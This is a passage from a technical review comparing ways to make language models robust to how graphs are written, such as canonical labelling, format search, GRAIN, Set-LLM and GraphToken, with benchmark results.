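Experiments from 2026 tested canonical forms on three small models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models had to classify graphs from five collections, including molecules, proteins and networks of film actors, for example by whether a molecule has a certain biological effect. The experimenters fine-tuned and tested a separate copy of each model on each way of writing the graphs.

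| How the graph is written | Mean accuracy | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacency list, original numbering | 68.5% | 512 |
| Edge list, original numbering | 68.5% | 616 |
| Canonical labelling by nauty | 73.3% | 612 |
| Canonical labelling by Bliss | 72.6% | 613 |
| Nodes ordered by breadth-first profile | 73.0% | 415 |
| Graph6 | 70.0% | 173 |
| NetLSD | 71.8% | 266 |
| Both canonical forms and the breadth-first order, combined | 75.8% | about 1,640 in three runs |

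Graph6 encodes the whole graph as a short string of characters. NetLSD summarizes the graph in numbers that don't depend on how the nodes are numbered, but it leaves out some detail. The breadth-first profile orders nodes by a quick rule that may give different results when the nodes are renamed, yet it did about as well as the exact tools with a third fewer tokens.

The gain from nauty's labelling ranged from 0.4 points on the proteins to 8.2 on a set of molecules called BZR. On BZR, the models given adjacency lists averaged only 73.3%, while always giving the more common answer would score about 79%. Part of the gain on BZR therefore only made up for this shortfall.

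The two exact tools also gave different results. On another set of molecules, the Llama model scored 88.4% with nauty's labelling and 82.5% with Bliss's. Some of that gap may be noise, but a canonical form only ensures that the model always receives the same text for a given graph, which may not be the text it handles best.

Each of these models was trained on the form it was tested on. A model such as G1 has already specialised in one format, so the converter should match its training data by writing plain edge lists in breadth-first order. G1 would then be more consistent, but renumbering the nodes could still lower its accuracy on bipartite matching, because the new numbers would usually break up the blocks of numbers that made those questions easier.

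### Choosing a format by trial

Once a program can write a graph in any format, the user still has to pick one. Xu and colleagues found no format that was best for every task in their GraphOmni benchmark, and they tried to automate the choice. They considered all 315 combinations of seven formats, nine prompt schemes and five open models. A small neural network chose the three components one after another, and its reward was the combination's accuracy on a set of test graphs. The language models received no training.

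The method tried about 70 of the 315 combinations for each of six tasks at three levels of difficulty. On average, the best combination it found was 93% as accurate as the best overall. It came within 2% of the best accuracy for connectivity, but reached only 73% of it for counting triangles in the largest graphs.

The paper compares this with the effort of trying all 315 combinations, which is an easy baseline to beat. The best of 70 randomly chosen combinations would on average rank fourth or fifth out of 315. Random search might therefore do just as well, and without a comparison against it, it's unclear how much the reinforcement learning adds.

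A second experiment tested one model, Qwen2.5, on finding the diameters of small graphs, and allowed more features of the prompt to vary at each stage. The best accuracy was 30% when only the punctuation between sentences and around the question could vary. It rose to 40% when the spacing between words and the capitalization could also vary, to 57% when the graph format was added, and to 63% when the prompt scheme was added. At that last stage there were 75,600 possible combinations, and the method tried 632 of them. It scored each one on only 30 questions, so the best scores are probably due in part to luck.

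This kind of search finds a format in which the model does well on average for one task, but it doesn't make the model more consistent across formats. The user still needs a converter to put every graph into the chosen format. In the first experiment, the search also selected the language model along with the format, so some of the accuracy came from picking a stronger model.

### Training on many versions of the same graph

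Converters work only when a program can read the input. Many real questions describe a graph in prose, with misleading details and several names for the same place. *GRAIN*, the study that compared naming schemes, trained a model for questions like these.

Its benchmark, GRIT, covers six problems, including shortest paths, colouring a graph with as few colours as possible, and finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. Each graph appears in eight versions. The question is either a standard graph problem or a realistic story, and the nodes have one of four kinds of name:

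| Kind of name | Example |
|---|---|
| Standard | Node 0, Node 1 |
| Random number | Server 8392, Server 104 |
| Meaningful | Xundral View, Knights Market |
| Mixed | Meaningless strings, with some nodes having more than one name |

A program writes the stories from fixed templates, so every version is certain to contain the same graph. The training set has 2,160 graphs and eight questions for each, or 17,280 questions in total.

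GRAIN, the trained system, uses an external solver to run graph algorithms. The model reads the question and writes the graph as a JSON adjacency list, along with the name of an algorithm and any details it needs, such as the start and end of a route. The solver runs the algorithm and returns the result, which the model uses to answer. In one example, someone wants to take a sick sibling from Xundral View to a hospital at Zaphrel Summit by the shortest walk. The model extracts the distances from the story, and the solver runs Dijkstra's algorithm (a standard method for finding shortest paths). The answer is 16 km.

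Training began with supervised fine-tuning on worked examples and continued with reinforcement learning. An attempt that broke the required layout received a penalty. Any other attempt received a score for its answer plus a score for the graph it had extracted:

overlap = (number of edges in both graphs) / (number of edges in either graph)

Suppose the true graph is the small one with a triangle and a tail, and the model extracts (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 3) and (2, 4). Three edges are in both graphs and five are in at least one, so the overlap is 3/5 = 0.6. For weighted graphs, an edge counts as a match only if its weight is also right.

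The paper calls this a structure invariance reward. It scores each attempt against the true graph and doesn't compare the model's output across the eight versions. But because the true graph is the same in all eight, a model that reads every version correctly will also be consistent.

The main results use a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. GRAIN averaged 95.76% over the six problems, while supervised fine-tuning averaged 89.10% with the solver and 37.11% without it. Most of the improvement therefore came from having a program run the algorithm, and reinforcement learning added another 6.66 points.

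The paper also reports results with parts of the method removed one at a time. Its figure for the full system in this test is 96.76%, one point higher than in the main results. The spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across naming schemes, calculated from the variance in the paper.

| Training | Accuracy | Gap between standard questions and stories | Spread across naming schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
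| Full method | 96.76% | 1.14 points | 0.7 points |
| No structure reward | 84.73% | 11.14 points | 1.2 points |
| No varied names | 79.21% | 4.11 points | 5.8 points |

Each part mostly prevented a different problem. Accuracy depended much more on how the nodes were named when training lacked varied names, and the model did much worse on stories than on standard questions without the structure reward.

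Both reduced versions also scored below the 89.10% that supervised fine-tuning with the solver had reached before reinforcement learning. Rewarding only the answer seems to have made the model worse at reading graphs. It extracted the exact graph 63.10% of the time, against 90.21% after supervised fine-tuning alone and 97.28% with the full method. This is possible because a wrong graph can still lead to the right answer. If the model leaves out a road that isn't on the shortest route, the solver finds the same route. Comparing answer accuracy with the rate of exact extraction suggests that, without the structure reward, the model answered at least a fifth of the questions correctly from a wrong graph.

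On scenarios and names that were not in the training data, GRAIN's accuracy fell by 7.80 points to 87.96%, while the accuracy of supervised fine-tuning with the solver fell by 15.77 points to 73.33%. GRAIN's advantage may be smaller, because an appendix reports that it scored 81.25% on 960 such questions, which would be a drop of about 14.5 points. On two outside benchmarks, GRAIN was 3 to 5 points ahead of supervised fine-tuning with the solver.

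GRAIN varies names and stories far more than data formats. The study didn't train it on matrices or doubled edge lists, or test it systematically on them. An ordinary parser would suit those formats better anyway, since it can read them instantly and without error, while GRAIN takes 44 seconds per question on average. GRAIN's strength is turning prose into a standard form, though it becomes less reliable as graphs grow. It extracted the exact graph 99.6% of the time with 10 to 15 nodes and 93.7% with 31 to 40.

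None of this shows whether varied training would make a model such as G1 consistent when it has to do the reasoning itself. To find out, researchers could train one copy of a base model on edge lists alone and another on the same number of questions in a mixture of edge lists, adjacency lists and JSON, then test both on matrices. If the second copy did better only on the formats in its mixture, it would have learned those formats without learning to ignore format in general.

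### Building order-independence into the network

Training can make consistent answers more likely but can't guarantee them. Egressy and Stühmer changed the transformer itself so that the order of items in a set has no effect on its output. Their Set-LLM makes four changes to an existing language model. These are easiest to follow with a prompt that contains the small graph's edges.

1. It removes the usual position numbers.
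2. It removes the causal mask, so that every token in the prompt can draw on every other. Together with the first change, this leaves a bag of words.
3. It adds new position numbers that start again for each item in a set. If the edges begin at position 6 and each takes up five tokens, then all four edges have positions 6 to 10. The text after the set continues from 26, where ordinary numbering would have reached.
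4. It adds a mask that prevents tokens in one item from drawing on tokens in another item of the same set.

The fourth change, the mask, is necessary because the new position numbers don't indicate which tokens belong together. The edge sets {(1, 2), (3, 4)} and {(1, 4), (3, 2)} both have 1 and 3 in first place and 2 and 4 in second, so the model couldn't tell them apart without the mask. With it, the 2 in (1, 2) can draw on the 1 beside it but not on the 3 in the other edge. Tokens outside the set can still draw on all the edges, which they combine in weighted averages that don't depend on the edges' order.

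Egressy and Stühmer proved that reordering the items can't change the output. They tested the design on multiple-choice questions, where the answer options form the set. The table gives results for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of science questions.

| Version of Gemma 2B | Average over all orders | Correct in every order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 55.2% | 23.7% |
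| Ordinary fine-tuning, vote over all orders | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Changes 1 and 2 | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| Changes 1 to 3 | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| All four changes | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| All four changes and extra general training | 65.0% | 65.0% |

The number of questions the ordinary model got right in every order was less than half the number it got right on average. Voting across all the orders also removes the effect of order, but it takes 24 runs for four options and would take 33! runs for a graph with 33 edges, while Set-LLM needs only one. Across five base models and four sets of questions, Set-LLM beat the ordinary model's average in 18 of 20 cases and the vote in 16.

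The changes alter the model so much that it has to be retrained, which took one to four hours per set of questions on a single high-end processor. To keep the guarantee in practice, Egressy and Stühmer also ran the model at 32-bit precision, which is slower. At lower precision, adding the same numbers in a different order produces small rounding differences that build up from layer to layer.

They suggest using the design for graphs, with the edges as a set, but they didn't test it. It would cover only some of a graph's symmetries:

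| Change to the graph's text | Covered by Set-LLM? |
|---|---|
| Order of the edges | Yes |
| Order of the two nodes in an edge | No, because the order inside each item still matters |
| Names of the nodes | No, because the tokens change |
| Edge list to adjacency list or matrix | No |
| Plain text to JSON or code | No |

For the small graph, Set-LLM would make 4,608 different inputs behave like 192. Sorting reduces the 4,608 to 12 and works with any model. Set-LLM has one advantage over sorting. Renaming the nodes would change the tokens but leave every edge in an equivalent position, whereas it also rearranges a sorted list.

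The mask could also make some graph problems harder. To find the path from node 1 to node 4, a model has to combine (1, 3) with (3, 4), but tokens in one edge can't attend to tokens in the other. The information would have to pass through the question or the model's written reasoning. Multiple-choice questions rarely depend on links between the options, so good results on them don't show how well the design would work for graphs.

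### Replacing the text with vectors

One way to avoid differences between text formats is not to write the graph as text at all. *Let Your Graph Do the Talking* (Perozzi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024) introduced GraphToken, an early system of this kind. A graph neural network encodes the graph's connections as a few vectors, which take the place of ordinary tokens at the start of the prompt, and the question follows as normal text. Training adjusts only the graph network and the layer that connects it to the language model, Google's PaLM 2.

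GraphToken reached 96.2% accuracy at finding a node's degree, compared with 29.2% for the best text prompt. Accuracy rose from 40.4% to 63.8% for shortest paths, but only from 15.8% to 26.4% for listing a node's neighbours. The comparison favours GraphToken because it was trained on each task and the text prompts weren't. The results also come from PaLM 2, an old model, so they are mainly of historical interest.

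GraphToken takes its input from a data structure in memory, so it makes no difference whether the graph was stored as JSON or a matrix. Perozzi and colleagues found that accuracy generally improved when they gave each node its own learned identity, and the improvement was especially clear in counting tasks. Adding these identities deliberately breaks equivariance, the property of graph neural networks that we might expect to keep node names from affecting GraphToken.

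This may be partly because a simple graph network has trouble telling a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles. Every node in both graphs has two neighbours, so if all the nodes start with the same number, their numbers still match after every step. Giving each node a distinct identity lets the network follow an individual node around the ring, but renaming the nodes can then change the answer again. The most accurate versions of GraphToken therefore lack a guarantee against this that the basic design could have provided.

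Even when a model receives the graph as vectors instead of text, the question is still text, and its wording can vary. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models* with a test called GTEval. They tested six models that receive graphs as vectors and classify nodes, for example by assigning a paper in a citation network to a subject. They kept the graph the same and changed the instructions in four ways: rewording the request, renaming the categories, asking for the least likely category, and replacing the request with nonsense about ducks planning a concert.

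The table gives each model's average over its data sets, in %. In the last two columns, a high score means the model didn't carry on with its usual task.

| Model | Original request | Reworded | New category names | Least likely category | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA | 84.3 | 81.5 | 13.5 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| GOFA | 70.0 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| InstructGLM | 82.4 | 56.4 | Invalid answers | 14.6 | Invalid answers |
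| GraphGPT | 54.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 82.4 |
| TEA-GLM | 47.5 | 35.7 | 35.3 | 55.5 | 60.3 |
| GraphTranslator | 26.6 | 16.0 | 20.9 | 70.7 | 91.1 |

LLaGA and GOFA looked the most robust when requests were reworded, probably because the request had little effect on their answers. They named a category about 96% of the time even when the request was replaced with the nonsense about ducks.

When a further experiment damaged the graph's connections, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 16.7% for an ordinary graph network and from 89.8% to 54.4% for LLaGA, but it barely changed for GraphGPT and TEA-GLM. Those two models also receive the text of the paper they are classifying and seem to have relied on it almost entirely. Yet when Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network on LLaGA's graph vectors, it could predict which nodes were linked. The vectors can therefore contain information about the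 connections that the language model doesn't use properly.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained LLaGA and GraphGPT with ten reworded requests and ten sets of category names, without adding any graphs. LLaGA's accuracy with new category names rose from 15.7% to 89.9% on the three data sets they used. But its score for avoiding its usual answer when asked for the least likely category fell from 2.7% to 1.6%, and its score on nonsense fell to zero. GraphGPT's scores on those two tests fell by 20 and 16 points.

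Varied training therefore helped only with the kinds of variation it included, which suggests that training on three graph formats may not help with a fourth. The evidence is indirect, though, because the two tests with worse results required the model to change its answer, whereas a new graph format requires it to keep the same answer.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it guarantees | What remains | Measured effect | Main cost |
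|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted edge list | Same prompt for any readable format and edge order | Node names | Removes losses from shuffling | A parser for each format |
| Canonical labelling | Same prompt after renaming too | Graphs described in prose | 4 to 5 points higher accuracy in small trained models | A labelling tool and translation of names |
| Search for a good format | Nothing | All sensitivity to format | 93% of the best known accuracy on average | About 70 trials per task and difficulty |
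| GRAIN | Nothing | Data formats largely untested | Drop of 7.80 points on new scenarios, against 15.77 | Reinforcement learning and a solver |
| Set-LLM | Same answer for any order of edges | Names, data structure and syntax | No loss in the worst order of answer options; untested on graphs | Retraining and high-precision arithmetic |
| GraphToken | Same input for any stored format | Node names in the most accurate versions, and the wording of questions | Degree accuracy up from 29.2% to 96.2% | A trained graph network for each task |

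Conversion is the best first choice when software can already read the graph. It works with any model, including those available only through a company's website, and a few trial questions can show which format to convert to. Canonical labelling is worth adding when node names are arbitrary and the same graph may appear with different names. If the question has a standard algorithm, the program that reads the graph can usually also run the algorithm, leaving the language model only to interpret the request and explain the result.

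When a graph is described in prose, a model has to extract it, and a system like GRAIN is more suitable. Its output can then go through the same sorting and labelling as any other graph. These steps can't correct a misread edge, so the system should also show the user the graph it extracted.
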